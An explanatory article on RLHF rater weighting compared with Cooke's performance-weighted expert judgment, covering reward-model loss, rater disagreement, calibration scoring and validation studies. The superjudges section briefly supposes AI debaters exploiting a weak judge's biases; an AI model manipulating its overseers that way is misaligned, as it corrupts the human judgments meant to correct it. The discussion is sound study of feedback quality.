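# Weighting human feedback providers by demonstrated judgment quality

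## How human judgments train a model, and where weights enter

Weighting human feedback providers by demonstrated judgment quality means giving some people's judgments more weight than others' when training an AI system, based on how well those people did on a test of judgment. These systems are mostly language models, programs that produce text. A developer first trains such a model to predict the next word over a very large body of writing, then adjusts it using judgments from people who compare its answers and mark the better one. Those comparisons usually count the same, whoever made them. In expert elicitation, the practice of asking specialists for estimates where hard data are missing, Cooke's method scores each expert on questions with known answers and gives the better scorers more influence.

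### From a choice to a score

A rater (also called an annotator, labeler or crowdworker) is a person who gives feedback on AI outputs. The rater reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks one, and the recorded choice is called a preference label. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected these labels. Raters held open-ended conversations with a model that gave two replies at each turn. For one dataset, they chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The raters largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They also marked how strong each preference was, but the researchers left out the weakest preferences and treated the rest as "binary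 and of equal weight".

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers get such data as of 2026. Much of it comes from data vendors, who organise professional raters and work from long written instructions. A small contract, at around $500,000, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Raters commonly answer on a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", or on an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers often then reduce the answer to A or B. Some teams use an AI model's preferences instead of human raters'.

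Lambert calls this one of the most opaque parts of the process, and Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, note that the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. The standard published method does not weight raters, but this lack of reporting makes it hard to tell from outside whether the largest laboratories already do.

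That method starts from a practical limit. No team could put every answer a model produces in training before a person, so a second model stands in for the raters. This is the reward model, usually a language model whose last layer the developer has swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score r. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual link between scores and choices, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

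P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so raters should pick A roughly 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result because the formula uses only the difference.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each label adds a loss of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. With the scores above, a label for A adds 0.31 and a label for B adds 1.31, and the less probable label also changes the scores more. The developer minimises the average loss over all n labels, so each label has weight 1/n. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts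 the language model toward answers that score well, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the labels to train the language model directly, without a reward model. It replaces r(A) − r(B) with the change in A's log-probability relative to a frozen reference copy of the model, minus the same change for B, all multiplied by a constant. Each label still has a 1/n share of the loss.

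### Equal per label, unequal per person

Raj (2026) points out in *PEBS* that the pooled calculation drops the rater's index and so fits an average rater who matches no actual individual. According to Liu and colleagues, the underlying statistical assumption is that all raters choose by the same mechanism.

A rater's share of the loss therefore equals that rater's share of the labels. In Anthropic's project, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data, or about 4% each on average. How raters are paid can also affect their share. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on the freelancing site Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers are paid by the task and produced data much faster.

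Suppose two raters label many pairs of the same kind, in which A is the better answer. One works fast and picks at random, choosing A in 40 of 80 labels. The other reads closely and chooses A in 19 of 20. When their labels are pooled, A wins 59 out of 100, and the reward model learns a score difference of about 0.36. If each rater instead gets half the influence, regardless of how many labels they made, A's share rises to 72.5% and the score difference to 0.97. With only the careful rater's labels, A's share is 95% and the score difference is 2.94.

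In expert elicitation, "equal weight" means that every judge has the same influence. Ordinary reward-model training does not provide even that, because raters who label more have more influence. The number of labels a rater produces is not evidence of good or bad judgment.

Raj tested one way to account for differences between raters. For each of 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset of preferences and scores, Raj fitted a personal slope and offset that convert the reward model's score into that person's own 0–100 rating, and pulled each estimate toward the group average to make it more stable. The error in predicting people's ratings fell by 8.6%. Accuracy at predicting which of two answers they would prefer stayed the same, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change the order of the scores on it. The correction adjusts for how generously each person scores, but it doesn't help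 decide whose judgment to trust.

### Selecting, filtering and weighting

Developers already treat raters unequally, in cruder ways. The general form of the loss multiplies each label's term by a weight w before adding the terms up. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, and its unweighted baseline sets every w to 1.

Selecting raters in effect gives a weight of 0 to every judgment the rejected candidates would have made. *Safe RLHF* (2023), for example, kept 70 of about 200 candidates after an assessment. Filtering means dropping labels after they are collected, as Bai and colleagues did with weak preferences. When several raters label the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice, a practice that *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as standard. This is also filtering,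 because every outvoted label gets a weight of 0.

Weighting proper allows the values in between, and values above 1. A label with weight 0.5 pulls half as hard as a full one, so two of them make one ordinary label. A performance weight is a number of this kind that depends on the rater's score on test questions and applies to all of that rater's labels. (Rater-specific temperatures, a close relative, put the number inside the sigmoid instead.)

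None of these methods can work better than the test used to measure raters' judgment. Bai and colleagues chose which raters to keep by spot-checking their writing rather than their labels. They conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would tend to judge better too. They later found that raters and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, and called this poor compared with similar projects. That result is not encouraging, but without a matching figure for people who wrote badly, we cannot tell whether the conjecture was right.

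There is some evidence that allowing weights between 0 and 1 is useful. Driss and colleagues trained small reward models on 155,577 preference labels from users of Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. They learned a separate weight for each label by calculating how a small change in that weight would alter the trained model's errors on a trusted set of comparisons in maths, science and coding. On comparisons held back for testing, the loss was 0.578, which was 15% lower than with all weights at 1. The best method that kept some labels and dropped the rest had a loss of 0.619.

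These weights apply to labels, not people, and part of the gain probably comes from favouring technical questions rather than good judgment. The keep-or-drop methods also estimated each label's value differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using graded weights instead of all-or-nothing ones. In a more relevant run, Driss and colleagues mixed in labels that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The learned weights for those labels gradually fell, and the reward model recovered in almost all cases.

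In the same experiments, when the selection methods kept only a small fraction of the labels, the remaining labels tended to favor longer answers, though nobody had asked for long answers. A reward model trained on such labels can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

### Superjudges

The hope of finding unusually good raters goes back at least to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). The paper discusses debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue over a question and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Irving and Askell's intuition was that debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. Strong judges can follow arguments they would never have thought of, but debaters can exploit a weak judge's biases. If so, debate would work only if the judge's ability were above some threshold.

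Encouraged by Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, Irving and Askell suggested that a similar programme might find, train or assemble "superjudges". Tetlock's project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and who kept doing so for years. These "superforecasters" owed their results partly to habits of thought that other people could learn. Brief training in probability still improved ordinary forecasters' predictions a year or two later, and superforecasters predicted even better when they worked in teams.

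Irving and Askell left open whether anyone can tell good judges from bad. They listed possible filters, such as comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, with those of people who had more time to think, or with the known judgment of experts. Ideally a filter would need no independent source of truth, but researchers would still need one during the experiments to test whether the filter worked. They warned that any filter would need careful scrutiny in case it biased the choice of judges. They also asked whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another.

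The analogy with forecasting is weakest on scoring. A forecast of an election can be scored once the election happens, but most preference labels have no such outcome to check against. Where a source of truth does exist, developers would train on it directly, as Irving and Askell observe. A superjudge programme therefore has to test people on questions with known answers and then rely on them for questions without known answers. The forecasting results also support selecting, training and grouping people at least as much as they support weighting them.

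### Why raters disagree

Giving more weight to better judges makes sense only if some of the people who disagree are judging worse than others. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three people judging each pair. The new raters matched the original label 59% of the time. Their agreement with one another was 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. De Langis and colleagues write that uneven quality of work, low confidence and differing opinions could explain such numbers. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell these causes apart.

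Weighting is best suited to disagreements caused by error. Xu and colleagues classify labels as errors when people give them for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misread instructions or trouble with the interface. Raters can also err through lack of knowledge or effort. For example, Bai and colleagues saw that their raters often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A rater who clicks the links deserves more influence on that question than one who does not. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the sources of disagreement, separates random from systematic variation, a distinction that matters for weighting. Random errors mostly flatten the scores, as with the coin-flipping rater above, and more labels from careful people will dilute them. But if most raters are misled by the same dead link, more labels of the same kind only reinforce the wrong answer in the reward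 model.

Sometimes a rater has no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. They recommend excluding or downweighting labels with no preference behind them. For preferences that raters make up on the spot, they advise asking better questions and interpreting the answers cautiously. Whether a rater has a settled view depends on the question as much as on the person, which is a problem for weighting raters by performance. Someone can have firm views on which summary is clearer but none on which of two replies is more politically neutral, so a single weight per rater will be wrong for one of those questions.

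The remaining source of disagreement is taste, a stable preference on which competent people can differ without either being wrong. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several raters judged each pair of answers, and found that raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In one example, two models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and one wrote 356 words while the other wrote 53. In another, raters split over two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". Giving one side more weight in such cases would only decide whose taste the model learns.

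Taste and vague prompts appear to account for most of the visible disagreement between raters in everyday chat data. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request played a part in over 75% of disagreements, while errors in the answers did so in 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These shares are rough, since a disagreement can have several causes and the people who sorted them by hand agreed only moderately. The shares also leave out mistakes that all the raters of a pair made together, because those pairs show no disagreement.

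## How Cooke's method scores and weights experts

Cooke's method, also called the classical model, combines several experts' answers into one probability distribution, giving more weight to experts who score better. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology proposed it with two colleagues in 1988. "Classical" refers to classical statistical testing, the source of the method's main score. In *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview, Cooke traces the first applications to ESTEC, the European Space Agency's technical centre. Nuclear safety work in the 1990s produced a standard guide to the procedure. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) lists sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, volcanic hazards and food-borne disease among the method's typical subjects.

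### What the method is for

According to *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008), Cooke's method is meant for quantities that science can tell us something about but that nobody can measure in practice. Nobody needs a panel of experts to find the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, and nobody has expertise in "the proclivities of a god". A suitable question is how toxic a substance is to humans. Researchers will not poison people to find out, but they may have measurements for other species, and questions about those measurements can then test the experts.

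The panels are small. Cooke and Goossens review 45 of them, and all but a few had between 4 and 19 members.

Cooke calls the goal rational consensus. The group agrees on a method before anyone sees the result. Members need not believe the result, but anyone who rejects it must name a requirement of scientific method that it violated. Cooke's four requirements are that reviewers can check all the data and calculations, that the experts' answers are tested against observations, that the scoring encourages experts to state their true opinions, and that nobody prejudges the experts.

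Cooke and Goossens distinguish this goal from a census, which surveys the views in a field, and from political consensus, which weights experts by the interests they represent. If there are no suitable test questions, they advise settling for a census or political consensus instead.

### From quantiles to a calibration score

Each expert answers target questions, which the study needs answered, and seed questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For every question, the expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. A 5% quantile of 30 means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is 30 or lower. The expert thinks the true value is equally likely to fall above or below the 50% quantile, or median, and is 90% sure that it lies between the 5% and 95% quantiles.

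Colson and Cooke (2018) give a simple version of the scoring idea in *Expert Elicitation*. An expert who gives 90% confidence ranges for ten quantities should expect one true value to fall outside its range. If each range really has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the probability of three or more misses is 0.07, and the probability of four or more is 0.01. The probability of five or more is only 0.002, so an expert with five misses is either very unlucky or overconfident.

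The full score also uses the medians, so it can detect an expert whose estimates are consistently too high or too low. The three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst sorts the true seed values into these intervals and writes the observed shares as s. The gap between s and p is

I(s, p) = Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k), summed over the four intervals.

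This is the relative entropy of s with respect to p. It is zero when the two match and larger the more they differ, and an empty interval adds nothing to the sum. With N seed questions, the analyst calculates 2N·I(s, p). If the expert's probabilities are correct and the seed questions are independent, this statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with that distribution exceeds the observed statistic. A score near 0 means that an expert with correct probabilities would almost never do so badly.

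Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For expert A, the numbers of true values in the four intervals, from lowest to highest, are 1, 4, 4 and 1. The statistic is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2), or about 0.89, and the calibration score is 0.83. For expert B, the numbers are 4, 1, 2 and 3, so seven of the ten true values lie outside B's 90% ranges. The statistic is 20 × (0.4 ln 8 + 0.1 ln 0.222 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6), or about 21.1, and the calibration score is 0.0001.

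Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that A's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions. A perfect score of 1 takes at least 20 questions, because ten values cannot be split into 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5.

Hanea and Nane also warn against reading much into differences between good scores. In one of their examples, two experts give identical answers to ten questions except for four medians, where one of them names the true value exactly. The method counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it, so that expert's counts change from 1, 4, 4, 1 to 1, 6, 2, 1. The score drops from 0.83 to 0.39, although the answers were better. Because the score is a p-value, even without such accidents an expert whose probabilities are exactly right should get scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many sets of questions.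 Hanea and Nane suggest treating anything above a threshold such as 0.05 as good. Of 322 experts in studies from before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05.

### The information score

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's answers are. A well-calibrated expert can still give ranges too wide to be of much use. For example, a range of 3% to 90% for the share of a population exposed to a hazard will probably contain the truth, but a range of 5% to 10% would be far more useful if it were equally reliable.

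To calculate it, the analyst chooses a background distribution, usually one that spreads probability evenly over a range. The range covers every expert's quantiles and the true value if known, plus a margin of 10% at each end. For answers that span more than about four orders of magnitude, the analyst uses a logarithmic scale. If r_k is the fraction of the background range inside the expert's k-th interval, the information for one question is

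Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k).

The average over the seed questions is the expert's information score. Quantiles that match the background give zero, and narrower ranges give more.

Suppose the questions ask for percentages and the background range runs from 0 to 100. If A's quantiles are typically 30, 50 and 70, the four intervals take up 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 of the range, and the information is 0.55. If B's are 40, 50 and 60, it is 1.15. Information also depends on how the quantiles are spaced. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 span more of the range than A's but also give 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

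The information score barely depends on the true values, so experts can raise it by narrowing their ranges. It also depends on the rest of the panel, because one expert with extreme answers can widen the background range and raise everyone else's score. Analysts therefore cannot strictly compare information scores from different studies.

### From scores to weights

To calculate each expert's weight, the analyst multiplies their calibration score by their information score, then divides the product by the sum of the panel's products. The table adds expert C, whose ranges are as narrow as B's. The numbers of true values falling in C's four intervals are 1, 6, 2 and 1.

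| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight, A and B only | Weight, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 99.98% | 50.2% |
| B | 0.0001 | 1.15 | 0.0001 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| C | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.452 | – | 49.8% |

B's ranges are half as wide as A's, which roughly doubles the information score, but B's calibration score is more than 8,000 times lower. To match A's weight, B would need an information score above 4,600. The highest information score recorded for those 322 experts was 3.81.

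Cooke intended this imbalance. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) explains that information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. An expert therefore cannot make up for being wrong too often by giving narrow ranges. Information matters mainly when experts have similar calibration, as A and C do. Even then, the formula treats A's calibration as twice as good as C's, a difference that Hanea and Nane would not take seriously.

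For each target question, the analyst then builds a full distribution from each expert's quantiles, spreading the probability evenly within each interval, and averages the distributions using the weights. Suppose A's quantiles for a target are 30, 50 and 70 and B's are 10, 20 and 30. A gives a 5% chance that the value is below 30, and B gives a 95% chance. The combined probability is 50% with equal weights but just over 5% with performance weights, almost the same as A's estimate.

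The method also has a cut-off. An expert whose calibration score falls below it gets zero weight. Cooke describes three ways to set it:

- The analyst can pick a fixed threshold, such as 0.05 or 0.01.
- The analyst can set it low enough to include everyone.
- The analyst can try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, score every resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the one with the highest product. This is the optimised version, and it often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

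In 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens review, a single expert received all the weight. One of these studies, on Dutch property rents, asked three portfolio managers and two risk analysts 16 seed questions about office rents in large cities. The last two columns below show the experts' weights without a cut-off and with the optimised cut-off.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Weight, no cut-off | Weight, optimised |
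|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager 1 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 65.9% | 100% |
| Portfolio manager 2 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 32.8% | 0 |
| Portfolio manager 3 | 0.020 | 0.16 | 0.7% | 0 |
| Risk analyst 2 | 0.0042 | 0.61 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Risk analyst 1 | 0.00006 | 1.54 | 0.02% | 0 |

The person with the narrowest ranges had by far the worst calibration. The equal-weight combination had a calibration score of 0.056, because 4 of the 16 true rents were above its medians. Yet its medians were slightly closer to the true rents than portfolio manager 1's. Cooke's method does not score this closeness. Hanea and Nane explain that seed questions come in different units, which makes it hard to average distances from the truth.

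Experts with zero weight still affect the result, because their answers help set the background range. In a study of ice sheets, removing one such expert from the panel lowered the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

The weights so far are global: an expert's weight is the same on every question. Item weights replace the expert's average information score with their information score on each question. If C gives a range as wide as A's on one target question, C's weight there falls from about 50% to 32%. This partly addresses the problem that a single weight per person will be wrong for some questions, but it works only if people give wider ranges when they know less. Cooke reports anecdotal evidence that item weights do better as experts get more training in stating probabilities.

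### Proper scoring rules

A scoring system can reward people for misreporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, and their score is the probability they gave to whatever happens. Reporting 70% earns 0.58 points on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but reporting 100% earns 0.7. *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2016) calls this the direct rule and shows that putting all the probability on the most likely outcome always gives the highest expected score.

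A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs, and strictly proper if misstating them always worsens it (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better. For a forecaster who believes the probability is q, the expected score is

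(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q. In the rain example, saying 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while saying 100% gives 0.30. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the Brier score for this reason. Bettors, by contrast, can raise their profits by staking more on near-certain events, whatever the quality of their forecasts.

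The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If it rains after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The logarithmic score is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero. Some developers cap the penalty by treating any probability below a floor, such as 0.001, as equal to the floor. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, points out that the capped score is no longer proper. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0005 gets a better expected score by reporting zero.

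Both scores are widely used. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The loss that developers minimise when they fit a reward model is also a logarithmic score, applied to the model's forecast of the rater's choice.

### Why Cooke scores the whole set of answers

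Cooke objects to the simpler approach of weighting experts by their average Brier scores because rules that score single questions reward honesty, which is not the same as quality. For example, someone who gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads gets the same total score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, even though the forecasts were plainly wrong about the coin in the second case.

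Cooke's other example concerns rain forecasts. In a simple version, two forecasters each give a 40% chance of rain on 500 days and a 60% chance on another 500. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as predicted, and the average Brier score is 0.24. For the second, it never rains on the 40% days and always rains on the 60% days. The second forecaster's probabilities are far from the actual frequencies, but the average Brier score is better, at 0.16.

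This is a weaker objection to the Brier score than it looks, because the second forecaster distinguishes wet days from dry ones perfectly and errs only by being too cautious. Many people would prefer those forecasts. Cooke's priority makes more sense when the stated probabilities go uncorrected into a risk calculation.

The classical model does encourage honesty, but in a weaker sense. Cooke proves that calibration times information, with a cut-off, is "asymptotically strictly proper" for average probabilities. If an expert who has given quantiles for many questions could then change the labels 5%, 50% and 95%, the labels that match the expert's real beliefs would earn the highest expected weight. With enough questions, false labels drive the expected calibration score to zero, while the expected score for honest labels stays above zero. The information score has an upper limit in the proof,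 so it cannot make up the difference.

The guarantee has several gaps. It applies only in the long run, and ten questions are too few for that. It assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent. It also covers only averages, so an expert could offset ranges they know are too wide on some questions with ranges they know are too narrow on others. Calleo notes that critics have long objected that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, and for a single question they are right. Cooke adds that the guarantee fails if the analyst waits to see the results before deciding to include everyone. The guarantee also doesn't cover the target questions, so an expert who recognises the seed questions could answer those honestly and then slant their answers to the target questions.

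The honesty requirement also restricts which weights the analyst can use. In the property study, portfolio managers 1 and 3 together would have scored higher than manager 1 alone. But manager 2 was better calibrated than manager 3, so the analyst could not give manager 3 any weight without also giving some to manager 2. Cooke and Goossens accept the lower score because they do not want an expert's influence to look haphazard or to invite gaming.

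### What a preference label lacks

Cooke's method needs several things that an ordinary preference label does not contain:

- It needs a stated probability. Calibration compares how sure people were with how often they were right, and a bare choice does not show how sure the rater was. "A is much better" does not help, because it describes the size of the difference between the answers and a rater can be unsure about that too.
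- It needs a true value that comes from somewhere other than the judges' own opinions.
- It needs a shared set of seed questions in the same format as the targets. In Anthropic's project, raters compared replies in their own conversations, so they had few if any comparisons in common.
- It needs a quantity on a numerical scale. Without one, there are no quantiles, no background range and no information score.

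Cooke also proposed a version for yes-or-no events, in which experts sort each event into a probability bin such as 10%, 20% or 90%. A rater comparing A and B could then report being 80% sure that A is better. But Hanea and Nane write that this version has had few applications, is not included in the standard software, and needs many more seed questions to give reliable scores.

A Brier or logarithmic score needs only a probability and a known answer for each comparison, and the comparisons need no numerical scale. If raters give no probabilities, seed questions can show only how often each rater picked the right answer.

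## Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Cooke's method takes more work than a plain average, because someone has to find seed questions and score every expert on them. The extra work is worthwhile only if the weighted combination estimates unknown quantities better than an equal-weight one. It usually does on Cooke's own measure, but the advantage is much smaller on questions that weren't used to set the weights. The remaining advantage comes from narrower ranges, not better calibration.

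### The 33-study comparison

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compares performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies that governments, universities and other organisations commissioned between 2006 and March 2015. The subjects ranged from haemophilia to Asian carp in Lake Erie. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions.

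They began with an in-sample test, which scores each combination on the same seed questions that set the weights. The score was calibration times information, as for individual experts. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies, by a factor of 3.36 on average (using the geometric mean, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out). Even the best-scoring expert alone would have beaten equal weights, by a factor of 1.84. But this test is too easy for performance weights, because the analyst picks the cut-off that gives the highest score on these same questions.

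An out-of-sample test uses questions that were not used to set the weights. The target questions would be ideal, but their answers rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke split the seed questions instead. In a study with ten seed questions, they set the weights on eight, scored the performance-weighted and equal-weighted combinations on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Their index is the average score with performance weights divided by the average score with equal weights.

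The index was above 1 in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two kinds of weights were equally good, the probability of a result at least that strong would be about 0.001. However, the typical ratio fell from 3.36 in-sample to 1.44 out-of-sample.

In-sample success was also a poor predictor of out-of-sample success in individual studies. Performance weights lost out-of-sample in seven studies, and they had won in-sample in all seven. In the one study where they had lost in-sample, they won out-of-sample by a factor of 1.73.

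Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights because weights based on fewer questions are unstable and less like the ones a real study would use. Performance weights did significantly better than equal weights whenever at least half of the questions were used to set them, so the result doesn't depend on using exactly 80%. With only 20% to 40% of the questions, performance weights won in just 19 or 20 studies, which could easily be chance.

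The index had no clear relation to the size of the panel or the number of seed questions, but it rose with the calibration of the best expert, with a rank correlation of 0.50. The typical index was 1.14 in studies where the best expert's calibration score was below 0.05 and 1.54 in the others, so weighting helped less when no expert on the panel was well calibrated.

### Why the product rewards narrower ranges

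Out of sample, the performance-weighted combinations had calibration scores about 75% as high as those of the equal-weight combinations, but their information scores were about twice as high. The product of the two scores was therefore about 1.5 times as high.

Cooke designed the product so that narrow ranges could not make up for poor calibration. This works when experts' calibration scores differ by factors of thousands, but much less well when the test has only two questions, because two questions can produce only five different calibration scores. The score is 0.94 if both true values fall inside the 90% ranges, one above its median and one below. It is 0.36 if both fall inside on the same side of their medians, 0.19 if one falls outside, and below 0.03 if both fall outside.

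Suppose one forecaster is perfectly calibrated, while another gives 90% ranges that contain the truth only 60% of the time, with the misses split evenly between the two ends. Over many two-question tests, their calibration scores would average about 0.56 and 0.33. If the overconfident forecaster's information score is 2 and the other's is 1, multiplying calibration by information gives the overconfident forecaster the higher score, about 0.65 to 0.56. On a longer test, the overconfident forecaster needs a larger information advantage. Cooke (2013) simulated the same two kinds of forecaster on five questions in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* and got average calibration scores of 0.50 and 0.23, so twice the information would not quite be enough.

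In practice, calibration falls less than in this example. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, including the original 33. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 42 of them. Their average out-of-sample calibration score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. If the earlier results did not change, all 16 added studies favoured performance weights.

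Cooke and colleagues do not regard the loss in calibration as serious. A perfectly calibrated expert would have an average calibration score of only about 0.5, and doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. The trade is reasonable for someone who needs a usable estimate, but worse for someone designing a dam, who needs a 90% range to contain the truth nine times in ten.

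Performance weights also did better when medians were judged by their distance from the true value, a measure that does not depend on the product. In 75 million out-of-sample predictions by Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani, the performance-weighted median was closer than the equal-weighted median 74% of the time. These predictions all reuse the answers from 62 sets of expert judgments, so they are far weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

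Cooke and colleagues also compared the errors of the combined distributions' medians with those of the simplest method, averaging the experts' own medians. The simple method's errors were typically 1.65 times those of the performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times those of the equal-weight distributions. These ratios imply that equal weights made errors about 13% larger than performance weights did. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for full distributions and combining them, and performance weighting added a little more. The 13% is probably too high, because the weights were calculated from the same questions used to measure the errors.

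### Clemen's challenge and the replies

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen of Duke University was the first to ask whether the method's advantage over equal weights would hold on questions that weren't used to set the weights. He also asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report each belief honestly. To test the advantage, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five.

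Clemen compared equal weights to an index fund that stock-market gurus never seem to beat. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied with a different test on 13 studies that had at least 16 seed questions each. He set the weights using half of each study's questions, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons, which has a probability of 0.0012 if there is no real difference.

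That probability assumes the 26 comparisons are independent, but each study supplies two with the same experts. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine studies, equal weights won both in two, and the other two studies were split. Leaving out the split studies, the probability of winning at least nine of eleven by chance is about 3%. This still favours performance weights, but much less strongly. In one of the nine studies, on soil, every combination scored below 0.001, so neither kind of weight produced a usable result.

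Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied Clemen's procedure to more studies. Their first analysis, of 28 studies, favoured performance weights. Their second, *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), covered 40 studies and found that the advantage was no longer clear. They doubted whether seed questions were worthwhile. Performance-weighted and equal-weighted combinations both did significantly better than the best single expert, which supports using a panel even if the weights don't matter. Colson and Cooke report large differences between Lin and Cheng's scores and the published scores for the same studies, so Lin and Cheng's results should be treated with some caution.

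Cooke's main objection is that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts did equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined chance of heads is 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses have one extra head, so the first expert looks better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined chance of heads rises to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. The test then scores this combination on the removed tail, which it gives only a 32% chance. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse. Over ten tosses, the probability of the observed results falls to about 1% of what it would have been with the original weights.

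The bias is real, but the example also shows a weakness in the method, because weights that change so much after one answer are unreliable. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, Cooke removed each of the 23 seed questions in turn. One expert's weight was 23% with all the questions, but it rose to 59% without one of them and fell to 0 without another. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions, and seven of those eight had weights that ranged from 0 to 100% across the splits. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests validate the method of weighting, but not any particular set of weights. This conclusion is of little help to an organiser who has only one set of seed questions and has to use the weights it gives.

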